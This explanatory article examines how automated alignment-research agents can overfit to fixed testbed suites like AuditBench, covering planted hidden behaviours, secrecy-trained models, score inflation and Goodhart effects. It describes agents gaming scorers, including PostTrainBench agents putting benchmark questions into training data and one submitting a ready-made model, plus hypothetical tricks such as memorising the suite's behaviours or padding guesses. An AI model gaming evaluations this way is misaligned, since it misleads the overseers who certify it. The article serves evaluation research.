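# Overfitting automated alignment researchers to a fixed suite of testbeds

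## What are automated alignment researchers, and how are they tested?

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction. Alignment research aims to get AI systems to behave as their developers intend, and to find out when they don't. The agent is usually a general-purpose language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, running in a loop with access to the research literature, a place to write and run code, and hardware for training or questioning other models. Part of the appeal is the low price. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine agents that worked a combined 800 hours at about $22 an hour, including computing costs.

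Developers want to know how good such an agent is before they give it real research. They usually test it on a suite, a fixed collection of small research problems (testbeds) whose answers the tester can check. The agent's score can help them decide how much research to trust it with, a decision called certification. But the suite is also the most convenient tool for improving the agent, and an agent improved against it can overfit, which means it scores well on the suite without having become a better researcher.

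### The research cycle

Agents that build things work in a cycle of reading, proposing, running, scoring and revising. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set five agents to work in parallel on reducing faults such as deception in small language models. Each agent reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web, and ranks a few candidate methods. It writes up its top choice as a short paper before it has any results. A monitoring model checks the code against the rules, and the agent then trains the model under study (the target model) for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator scores the trained model. The agent posts the result where the other four can read it, and a new session begins with a memory file of what the agent has already tried.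 This continues for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising. Hill-climbing means repeatedly proposing a change, scoring it, and keeping it if the score rises.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built another kind of agent, which investigates what individual components inside a language model do. In each round, it reads the previous round's results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and chooses the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component.

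In a hypothetical investigation, a research agent has to find out what is wrong with a chat model that steers customers towards Corvex, a maker of kitchen appliances. The agent reads about biases found in other chat models and guesses that this one flatters its users. It runs fifty conversations meant to bring out the flattery and finds little evidence of it, but two of the conversations end with praise for a Corvex kettle. The agent then drops its guess, asks the model for advice on toasters, blenders and vacuum cleaners, counts the brand names in the answers, and reports that the model favours Corvex.

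An agent that builds a fix gets a score after every attempt and can use it to guide the next one, while the agent investigating the chat model sees only its own experimental results. Only the tester sees that agent's grade, which comes at the end.

### Grading by planted properties

If nobody knows in advance what is wrong with the chat model, it is hard to tell whether the report is correct. Corvex may simply make good kettles, or the model may favour Corvex but also do something much worse that the agent missed. A report of "nothing found" would be even harder to grade.

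Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion for success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Experts can verify success on what they call crisp tasks. Research on AI capabilities mostly has crisp feedback, because researchers can train a model, run a benchmark and look at the score. The corresponding feedback for alignment would be whether a deployed model does harm, but nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. Researchers therefore measure proxies and then make a judgement, itself fuzzy, about what the proxies mean.

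One approach is to use published human research as the answer key. Haklay and colleagues tried this on six analyses from the literature, and their agent looked competitive with the experts. But when they checked the answer key, they found that one analysis had labelled a component as attending to the previous token (roughly, the previous word), although that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases over 150 ordinary text samples. An agent that disagreed with that label may well have been right. The underlying model also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published results, and a version that ran no experiments and only interpreted a fixed batch of outputs did about as well as the full agent. Agreement with the experts was therefore weak evidence that the agent had done any research.

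Planting a property in a model gives the tester a better answer key. Someone trains the chat model to favour Corvex, writes that fact down, and gives the agent the model without the note. The agent investigates and reports, and a scorer compares the report with the note. The scorer is often another language model. For example, in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the agent submits ten guesses about each model, and a classifier decides whether any of them describes the planted behaviour.

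The idea began with human investigators. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know how it had been trained, to find the objective. A team can play this kind of auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the teams with agents, since a fresh copy of an agent has no memory of the previous attempt. Under realistic conditions, single agents solved the game 13% of the time, rising to 42% when an outer loop pooled the findings of many agents running in parallel.

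Researchers already use planted properties to make judgements close to certification. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic openly. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. The researchers took this as a sign that Anthropic's audit would detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

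Even before anyone optimises against it, the answer key is limited because it covers only what somebody planted. If the chat model also flattered its users all along, an agent that reported the flattery but missed Corvex would fail even though its report was true. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this problem about their own models, which kept whatever quirks the original model had. They also warn that a behaviour added by brief extra training may be easier to find than one that arose more diffusely, so a score on planted properties may overstate how well an agent would do on a natural fault.

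### Development, selection and training

A suite can put pressure on an agent by three routes, and they leave different traces.

In development, people change the agent's prompts and tools, run the suite again and keep what helps. The agent remembers nothing from earlier runs, but its developers can use what they learned from those runs when they make changes. Suppose the Corvex model is one of twenty testbeds and the agent keeps failing to find its fault. A developer reads the transcripts and adds two instructions to the prompt. The first is to test several hypotheses before settling on any, and the second is to ask for shopping advice early and count the brands. Either instruction raises the score, although the first would help with almost any model and the second helps only where the fault is a commercial bias.

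In its auditing work, Anthropic used the hidden-objective game both to develop its investigator and to test it. It called this "dev/test contamination" and warned that the results might be unrepresentative despite its precautions against overfitting. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on only 12 of their 56 models, but their reported results include those 12. Neither group measured how much the reuse inflated its scores.

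Outside alignment research, *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of overfitting in automated agent development, where a program rewrites an agent's prompts, notes and tools, leaves the underlying model alone, and keeps the versions that score higher. The researchers audited the largest gains reported on twelve benchmarks, including ones for spreadsheets and office work. Adding a single sentence to the untuned agent's instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically adapted the agent to a quirk of the scoring, such as a grader that credited only one answer format. After the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8. Because the audit targeted the largest gains, these figures are weak evidence about modest ones, but they show that a big improvement on a fixed test can come almost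 entirely from a trick specific to that test.

Selection can overfit an agent to the suite without anyone editing the agent. A laboratory might build eight versions, run them all on the suite and keep the top scorer. That version may be the most skilled, but it may also have been lucky or have a habit that happens to suit the testbeds, such as often asking about shopping. A second run on the same suite tends to expose luck but not the habit, which helps the agent again. Chen and colleagues note the problem of luck in their own results, where the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. Their candidates were training methods, but the same bias applies when selecting among agents.

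Training changes the agent most deeply. An algorithm adjusts the agent's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, to make whatever earned a high score more likely. This can teach the agent to count brands even if no developer notices that doing so raises the score, and there may be no line in a prompt for an outsider to read and question.

*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) provides the closest direct evidence about training on planted properties. It trained an auditing tool called an "introspector" on 520 models with known behaviours. The introspector is a small add-on that makes a model describe in words what its extra training taught it. After 300 training steps, it had been trained on each model about 18 times and had nearly memorised the set, so a test on those same models would have shown near-perfect performance. Its performance on AuditBench, whose models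 it had never trained on, peaked at around the same point and then slipped slightly. At that peak, it named the hidden behaviour in only about 15% of its answers.

Training on planted properties can teach something that carries over to other collections of planted models. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar add-on with a larger base model and gave it to an investigator agent. On AuditBench, a different collection from the one used in training, the agent identified the planted behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool.

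This matters for certification because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people optimise it. Before anyone has tuned an agent to the twenty testbeds, the most plausible way for it to score well is to investigate well, so a high score is decent evidence of skill. After tuning, the agent could get the same score because it has been fitted to those testbeds. It may also have become much better at investigating, but the score can no longer show this. Certification concerns models with faults that nobody has planted or described, and the suite contains no such cases.

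### Overfitted agents and overfitted methods

Suppose the agent has found the model's bias towards Corvex and must now remove it. It repeatedly adjusts a training recipe to improve its score on a test made up of requests for kettle recommendations. After forty attempts, the trained model never mentions Corvex on the test. But the recipe has taught the model not to name kettle brands, and the model still favours Corvex when users ask about vacuum cleaners.

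Here the method has overfitted. The agent may be a general-purpose model that nobody tuned on a suite, and all the fitting happened within one run, through repeated looks at one test. An agent can also be overfitted when its method is sound. If its developers had trained it on commercial bias for months, it might produce a sound method for Corvex and then struggle with a model that sabotages code.

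Much of the available evidence is about the methods that agents produce. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that a method its agents discovered on small models gave no gain beyond noise on a production model, and remarks that such ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the data and models at hand. An agent that regularly hands over brittle methods either lacks some of the care that leads a good researcher to ask whether a finding holds elsewhere, or had no means of checking. The result also shows that repeated scoring against a fixed target can produce gains that don't carry over to other settings. A developer who tunes an agent against a fixed suite is running much the same loop, with the agent in place of the method.

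It does not show that the agent's own habits have become specific to a suite, since nothing in the experiment changed the agent. Similarly, when a method passes a held-out test, one that the agent never saw, the result shows that the method generalises, but not that the agent would do equally well on a different research problem. Finding that out requires testing the agent on different research problems.

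Few studies optimise a research agent on a suite of planted properties and then measure how that affects its performance elsewhere. The other relevant evidence is indirect. Work on trained auditing tools uses the right testbeds, but it optimises an add-on that answers questions and doesn't plan experiments. Zeng and colleagues optimised whole agents, but on tasks that have little to do with alignment. Other studies observe research agents working on different checkable problems. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents had to train language models, some raised their scores by adding benchmark questions to the training data, and one abandoned training and submitted a ready-made model. Such cases show what an agent will do under a fixed scorer within a single run, but not how months of tuning would change it. The last kind of evidence comes from testing discovered methods on new data and models.

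Shenoy and colleagues come closest to the missing design, because they trained on one collection of planted models and tested on another, AuditBench. But the two were not fully separate. Three of the researchers also worked on AuditBench, and the team chose six of its eight categories of training model because that mix gave the best overall performance. If "overall" included AuditBench, the test results influenced the tool's design.

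## What can an agent learn from a fixed suite besides research?

AuditBench, the suite on which Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on, is large and well documented, so it is a good case for studying what an agent could learn from a suite besides research skill. It has 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These range from flattering the user to subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions.

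### How AuditBench works

The designers built every model from Llama 3.3 70B and planted a behaviour in each in one of two ways. They trained half of the models on tens of thousands of synthetic documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI system that has the behaviour, and the other half on conversations in which an assistant displays it.

Many of the resulting models admitted their trained behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%. The designers therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to imitate answers with any confession edited out. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also showed them examples of what not to say, and it cut the confession rate to 1 or 2%. Two construction methods and two kinds of secrecy training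 give four versions of each behaviour.

The agent that audits these models is based on Claude. By default it can only chat with the target and write its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. The designers then add one tool at a time, such as a readout of the target's internal activity, and see whether the success rate rises. The agent makes 16 attempts at each model with each tool. It keeps a research log and writes a separate file on each behaviour it suspects. At the end it narrows these to at most ten for the scorer, which gives no credit for vague observations.

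The designers tell the agent in its instructions that they have planted a behaviour in the target, and they ask it to keep exploring even if it is certain it has found that behaviour. They also ask it not to delete a weaker candidate just because another looks stronger.

### What the suite gives away

An agent tuned on AuditBench could memorise the suite's 14 behaviours. It could then submit the same ten every time, without messaging the target, and be right about 40 of the 56 models, or 71%. The best tool in the designers' own tests reached 58%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion show up in nearly every response from the models that have them. An agent that checked for those three, and otherwise submitted ten of the remaining eleven, would reach 93% if the check never failed. It would score zero on the Corvex model, whose behaviour, favouring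 a brand of kettle, isn't one of the 14.

A developer would probably notice an agent that never talked to its target, but a milder form of the same habit would be harder to spot. Five of the 14 behaviours concern AI research or policy, such as inventing citations on AI safety or casting doubt on AI regulation. An agent that learned to raise those subjects early would find more of the planted behaviours, and its transcripts would look like a good investigator's. If it were given the Corvex model, it would start by asking about AI regulation.

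The scoring also rewards padding. A run with one correct report and nine false ones scores the same as a run with only the correct one, so an agent gains by filling all ten places with guesses that are as varied as possible. This would work poorly in a pre-release audit, where somebody has to follow up each report. If nine in ten are false, people will either stop reading them or delay the release over faults the model doesn't have.

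In AuditBench there is always something to find, so the agent also never has to decide whether anything is there. A report of "nothing found" always scores zero, so tuning would push an agent towards reporting even its weakest suspicion as a finding.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) reports that an ordinary Llama model, when pressed to reveal its hidden goal, sometimes makes one up. In 9% of its answers the invented goal was to seek users' emotional attachment, and in 6.5% it was self-promotion, both of which are AuditBench behaviours. An agent that believed these answers would sometimes be right on AuditBench, but it would raise a false alarm on a model with no hidden goal. AuditBench includes no such models, so it would not discourage the agent from believing invented goals.

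The planted behaviour may be less reliably present in some models than in others. In the designers' tests, all 56 models showed their behaviours well above the level of the original Llama. But the designers also made smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered these by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with the original Qwen model, and used seven in their experiment. If a model hardly ever shows its behaviour, an agent is unlikely to find it by watching the model, but could still score by guessing from the list.

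Finally, all of the models play PRISM-4, a model made by an invented company called Nexus Research. The document-trained models have learned from thousands of texts about what is wrong with PRISM-4. An agent could learn to ask its target to continue a news story about PRISM-4's strange behaviour, to try to get it to reproduce those texts. This would not work for a fault that nobody has discovered, because the target would not have been trained on any texts about it.

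### Traces of how the designers made the models

The most effective tool in AuditBench works in much the same way. In text completion, the target continues a fragment of plain text that lacks the formatting of a conversation. The "scaffolded" version adds a helper model that writes 20 or 100 fragments, such as the start of a letter or an internal memo, and collects the continuations for the agent to read.

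The agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with scaffolded text completion, but results varied widely between groups of models. In the easiest group, the document-trained models with supervised secrecy training, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs with scaffolded text completion. In the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with KTO, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered it. Tools can lower the success rate by producing false leads. For example, steering a target's internal activity towards honesty often made it report misalignment that it didn't have.

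Text completion suits document-trained models because they learned about the behaviour by predicting the next word of plain documents, and the tool gives them a plain document to continue. The secrecy training took place in conversations, so it probably did less to suppress what the models write elsewhere. Conversation-trained models saw only examples of the behaviour, so they have no such documents to reproduce. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that these models may not be able to describe what they learned, because they rarely described their behaviours even before the secrecy training.

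Models trained on conversations can leak their training data in another way. One AuditBench behaviour is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally, so an agent that never mentions Anthropic will see nothing odd. Sheshadri and colleagues report that when a tool had such a model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, because its training conversations had featured such people. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different laboratories and correctly identified the behaviour. The comparison was sound research, but the clue that prompted it was a by-product of how the designers had planted the behaviour.

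Some traces come from mistakes. In the first release of AuditBench, about 11% of the training pairs for KTO marked a user's message, instead of an assistant's, as the good example. The models learned to finish an answer and then write the user's reply. The designers later scanned about 11,000 audit transcripts and found this habit in a fifth of them, nearly all from KTO-trained models. An agent tuned on that release could have learned to recognise a KTO-trained target by this habit and change its tactics. The designers have since corrected the data, retrained the affected models and rerun their experiments, so recognising targets this way would now fail even on AuditBench. The correction also makes older scores hard to compare with newer ones. Shenoy and colleagues' 53% for the next-best tool predates the correction, and the best tool in the corrected results scores 58.0%.

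The designers used a general-purpose model that they hadn't trained on the suite, so these results don't show overfitting. They show that the agent's success depends on how the designers made the targets. But they also suggest what tuning would do. When agents had text completion without the helper model, they didn't use it at all in two-thirds of their runs. A developer could probably raise the score by adding a line to the prompt that tells the agent to try text completion first, and training might instil the same habit without that line. The agent would then do better on document-trained models but little or no better on the hardest conversation-trained ones. Nobody knows which of these two kinds of model more closely resembles one with a natural fault.

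### Traces inside the models

Planted behaviours can also show up in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran random web text through the original and trained versions of each model and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. When they added this difference to the trained model's activations as it wrote, its output drifted towards the training material. For example, a model trained on false baking facts began to write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

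An agent with access to this information identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat managed 39%, although it could send ten times as many prompts. The first agent still succeeded for 82% when it could send no prompts of its own. It could read the outputs of the analysis, so it needed very little investigation to score well.

Minder and colleagues think that the targets had overfitted. Every training sample shared a subject, so a model could improve its predictions by representing that subject regardless of its input. When they tested this by removing the corresponding part of the activations, the models became worse at predicting their training material and, in two cases out of three, better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training weakened the traces. When half the mixture was unrelated text, no agent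 averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, although some models also learned the planted facts less well. Training a model to chat, which covers many subjects, left faint traces or none. An agent that came to rely on these traces would therefore lose its main clue when a fault came from training on many subjects.

This may help explain why AuditBench's conversation-trained models are harder to audit, since half of their training conversations began with ordinary chat messages. Shenoy and colleagues took similar precautions with the models they used to train their add-on. They mixed in general chat and rewrote answers in which a model stated its own rule, so the add-on couldn't learn to depend on such cues.

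AuditBench's designers didn't match the strength of a behaviour across its four versions, so some versions may be easier to audit simply because they show the behaviour more often. This complicates any attempt to correct for how a model was built by marking down scores on the easier kinds. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of this difference in strength. They used seven training methods to build 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read the models' internal activity still did much better on some versions than on others.

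No simple correction to the scores would fix this, because the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. A more consistent finding by Szablewski and colleagues was that quirks were often harder to detect when they were worked into the model's original training instead of added afterwards. They consider this method more realistic, which suggests that scores on the usual test models, whose quirks are added afterwards, are too optimistic. However, their models had only about a billion parameters, and they tested interpretability tools instead of full investigator agents, so the effect on a suite such as AuditBench could be larger or smaller.

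### Tuning on part of the suite

AuditBench did a fairly limited amount of tuning on its own suite. It used 12 models to choose settings such as how strongly to steer a target's activations and how much of a noisy readout to discard, and then included those models in its results. The 12 models cover six of the 14 behaviours, and all had supervised secrecy training. AuditBench breaks its results down by behaviour but doesn't give a separate average for the eight behaviours not used in tuning, which would have shown whether the tools do worse on them.

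The inflation is probably small, because the settings were a handful of numbers, each chosen from 15 options or fewer. That leaves much less room for overfitting than rewriting an agent's prompt or training its weights. Leaving out the 12 models used for tuning would not be enough to measure the inflation, because each behaviour comes in four versions and another 12 models share a behaviour with those. A cleaner check would drop all 24 and score the remaining 32. Those 32 still share PRISM-4 and both construction methods with the dropped models, so the check could show that a tool had become specific to the six dropped behaviours, but not that it worked only on models made in these two ways.

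The designers warn that a suite built around a single way of making models can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets, and they recommend testing on many different kinds of models. If they had built only the easiest of their four groups, they would have reported a success rate of 86.6% for scaffolded text completion and had no data showing that the tool adds almost nothing on the hardest group.

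## How does repeated scoring inflate results?

Scores on a suite can rise even when the suite has no quirks for an agent to exploit. Picking the top scorer favours luck as well as skill, and luck can also build up over many rounds if the developer uses each score to decide what to try next.

### Picking the top scorer

Suppose a laboratory has 20 equally good agents, each of which would find the planted behaviour in 50% of an endless supply of similar testbeds. On a suite of 56 testbeds, their scores will vary around 50% by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of these chance deviations, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 56), or about 6.7 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The laboratory should therefore expect its top-scoring agent to score about 62%, which is 12 points higher than the same agent would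 average on new testbeds.

This treats the 56 testbeds as independent. But AuditBench has four versions of each of its 14 behaviours, and an agent that thinks to ask about Russia has a better chance with all four versions of the related behaviour. If agents always found all four or none, the suite would amount to 14 independent tests. The standard error would then be 13.4 points, and the winner would score about 75%, which is 25 points too high. AuditBench lies somewhere between 14 and 56 independent tests. Running an agent several times on each model averages out the luck of a single conversation, but not the luck of which behaviours the designers chose.

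The bias is smaller if the agents resemble each other. Twenty versions of one agent will mostly succeed and fail on the same testbeds, so their scores move together and luck adds less to the winner's lead. If the correlation between scores is 0.75, the bias halves, from 12 points to 6.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias on real leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models shared the top score of 79.2%, which the paper estimates was inflated by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that. Keeping a benchmark private doesn't reduce the bias, because it comes from chance and not from leaked answers. Adding tasks does, but the bias shrinks only with the square root of their number. For the 20 equally good agents, reducing it to one point would take about 8,700 independent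 testbeds.

Real candidates differ in skill, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the part that isn't:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, which is 1.87 for 20 candidates. If the standard deviation is 10 points and half of the variance is real, the best of 20 candidates will look about 19 points better than average. About half of that lead will disappear on a fresh test.

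Hill-climbing can make an agent worse while its score goes up. Suppose a change to the prompt lowers the agent's true success rate by 5 points, and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. The score will rise about 16% of the time. When it does, noise has added 7.6 points on average, so the developer sees an average gain of 2.6 points and keeps the harmful change.

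### When each attempt depends on the last

Luck has a fairly low ceiling if the developer lists all the candidates before running any of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the score of one such candidate on n independent test items will miss its true rate by more than ε with a probability of at most 2exp(−2nε²). With k candidates, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total to δ, the chance of error the developer will accept, and solving for ε gives

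ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

The error grows in proportion to √(log k / n), where k is the number of candidates and n is the number of test items, so it rises slowly as candidates are added. On 4,000 test items, with 95% confidence, no score is off by more than 3.1 points for 50 candidates or 3.6 points for 1,000.

Developers rarely work from a fixed list. They usually choose each attempt based on earlier scores on the same test, which is called adaptive reuse. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes this in machine-learning competitions, where a team refines its approach after a better score and tries something else after a worse one. The team's model then depends on the test data, even if nobody on the team has seen them. The formula no longer applies, because it requires a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the test. The fiftieth candidate could be any of a huge number, one for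 each possible history of scores.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how badly repeated scoring can inflate results, using an attack that needs no skill. A test has n yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. The attacker fills in k answer sheets at random, submits them, and keeps the ones that score at least 50%, which is about half of them. For the final submission, the attacker answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets kept.

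Each of those sheets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more than half the time, by a margin of around 1/√n. The vote adds up these margins while most of the random disagreement cancels out, which multiplies the margin by roughly √k. The final sheet beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), as long as that amount is small. With 1,000 random sheets and 4,000 questions, a normal approximation gives a score of about 61%, although the attacker knows nothing about the answers and would get 50% on new questions. Only the last submission uses the scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to exceed the 3.6-point limit.

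A suite of a few dozen testbeds is much easier to overfit. On a test of 56 yes-or-no questions, 100 random answer sheets are enough to raise the final score to about 76%. Developers of research agents can do something similar without meaning to. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes to an agent's prompt. None makes the agent a better researcher, but each happens to help on some testbeds and hurt on others. If the developer combines all the changes that raised the score, the resulting prompt may fit the suite much as the majority vote fits the test. The effect would probably be weaker, because changes to a prompt don't combine as neatly as votes.

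An ordinary-looking analysis can have the same problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which an analyst tries to predict random coin-flip labels from 10,000 irrelevant variables. The analyst has 10,000 examples to learn from and another 10,000 held back as a check (the holdout). The analyst keeps only the variables whose correlation with the labels has the same sign in both sets and is large enough in the holdout, then picks the 500 with the strongest correlations in the learning data. Testing the finished predictor on that same holdout gives an accuracy of over 63%, although no predictor can truly do better than 50%.

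### Rationing the feedback

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout. The analyst can use the learning data freely. To check a result, the analyst submits it to Thresholdout, which compares its average on the learning data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, Thresholdout returns the learning-data average, so the analyst learns only that the two averages are close. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more results.

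The noise keeps any single item in the holdout from having much influence on the answers, a property called differential privacy. Because an analyst can't learn much about any one item, they can't fit a result closely to the items. In the simulation, Thresholdout removed the false 63%. Hardt says that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the holdout allows about four times as many.

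The proven guarantee needs far more data than any alignment suite has. Answering 50 questions with an error of at most 10 points and 95% confidence takes more than a million holdout items under the proof's constants, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend those constants for direct use, and they used looser settings in their simulation. Their method also needs a large set of practice testbeds from the same source as the holdout, because it compares the two.

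Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is designed to keep only each participant's best score accurate. It releases a new score, rounded, when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 5 points, a participant can set at most about 20 new records, however many times they submit, so they learn little about the test. The worst-case error is proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. To keep the error constant, a test that reports every score exactly has to grow in proportion to the number of submissions, whereas with the Ladder it has to grow only with the logarithm of that number.

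This saving depends on having one participant and one ranking. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) considers participants who hold several accounts, and its guarantee needs a test set that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten copies of an agent that keep separate records but share what they learn would also need a proportionally larger test set.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that using several rankings causes a similar problem. A submission that isn't the best overall may still be the best on one criterion, or under some weighting of the criteria. As a result, many more submissions set records, and each record reveals something about the test set. Once the number of criteria reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of attempts, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of attempts.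 A suite that reports a separate score for each planted behaviour provides this kind of feedback.

Allouah and Duchi tried a version of the majority-vote attack on four real benchmarks for language models. Instead of random answer sheets, they used random rules for choosing which of two models answers each prompt. They revealed a submission's score on each task only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. In 95% of trials, the attack's final submission ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data. This happened in about half of trials when they revealed only new records in the overall score. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and the researchers leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

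### One bit per attempt

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, restrict the feedback further. Their research agents learn only whether the latest attempt beat the best so far, which is one bit of information. The agents still found good models in their experiments. This restriction makes it possible to calculate a limit on overfitting by counting.

If everything random in the agent's behaviour is fixed, such as its sampling seeds, then what the agent does next depends only on the yes-or-no answers it has received. Each possible sequence of answers therefore leads to one final candidate, which someone could in principle work out without looking at the test. The complete list of these candidates doesn't depend on the test, so the earlier formula still applies, with the length of the list in place of k.

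With 50 attempts, the first always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. For a candidate that is the seventh improvement, the other six must fall somewhere among the remaining 49 attempts, and there are about 14 million ways to place them. In general, the number of possible histories for the j-th improvement in T attempts is the binomial coefficient N = C(T − 1, j − 1). Bertran and colleagues allow at most seven improvements and divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, so δ is 0.05/7. The half-width, which is the most that the score can differ from the true rate in either direction, is

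ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

N is 1 for the first improvement and about 14 million for the seventh. Bertran and colleagues calculated the half-widths for 5,000 test items, and the other values in this table come from the same formula.

| Independent test items | Half-width at the first improvement | Half-width at the seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,100 | 5.1 points | 10 points |
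| 56 | 22 points | 44 points |
| 14 | 45 points | 89 points |

If an agent reached 80% on 56 independent testbeds at its seventh improvement, the formula would guarantee only that its true rate is above about 36%. Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter version for pass-or-fail tests, which can halve the interval when accuracy is high and the test is large, but here it raises the lower limit only to about 37%. With 14 independent items, the guarantee is almost uninformative.

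These are worst-case limits, and the actual inflation will usually be smaller. Much of the width comes from the size of the suite rather than its reuse, because the same method gives a half-width of 18 points for a single agent that runs once on 56 items. But a developer who wants a guarantee can't get a useful one from a few dozen testbeds, even with feedback this sparse. Reporting exact scores makes the half-width much larger. A suite of 56 pass-or-fail testbeds has 57 possible scores, and if the agent saw its score after each of 50 attempts, the same counting argument would give a half-width of more than 100 points.

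The guarantee also has conditions that are easy to break. The developer must fix the number of attempts and improvements before starting, because choosing them afterwards to make the interval look good invalidates the calculation. The single bit must also be the only information about the test that reaches the agent. A developer who reads the transcripts of failed runs and edits the prompt passes on far more than one bit. This condition also fails if the underlying model memorised parts of the test during its original training.

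### Four ways a score can come apart from skill

Chance is only one reason a score can rise without the researcher improving. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its connection to the goal. Here the measure is the suite score, and the goal is skill at finding faults that nobody planted.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high score also chooses favourable noise. If 20 agents are equally good, for example, the top scorer leads only because of noise. Adding testbeds reduces the noise that comes from having few of them, but it doesn't fix a lasting mismatch between the suite and the goal. For example, some agents may be better at finding planted faults than natural ones, and choosing the top scorer will favour them however many planted faults the suite contains.

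Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a measure into a range where it no longer tracks the goal. Among untuned agents, those that report their suspicions readily may score higher on AuditBench and also find more natural faults, because more hesitant agents miss some. Tuning could push this tendency until the agent reports ten faults in every model. It would score well on AuditBench, and just as well on more testbeds of the same kind, but be useless on models that are mostly harmless. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change abruptly.

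Causal Goodhart involves raising the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Suppose a developer notices that the grading model often fails to match a correct report with the answer key, and rewrites the agent's report template to use the answer key's wording. The score rises, but the agent finds the same faults as before. This would work as well on the thousandth testbed as on the first, so a larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of the false gain.

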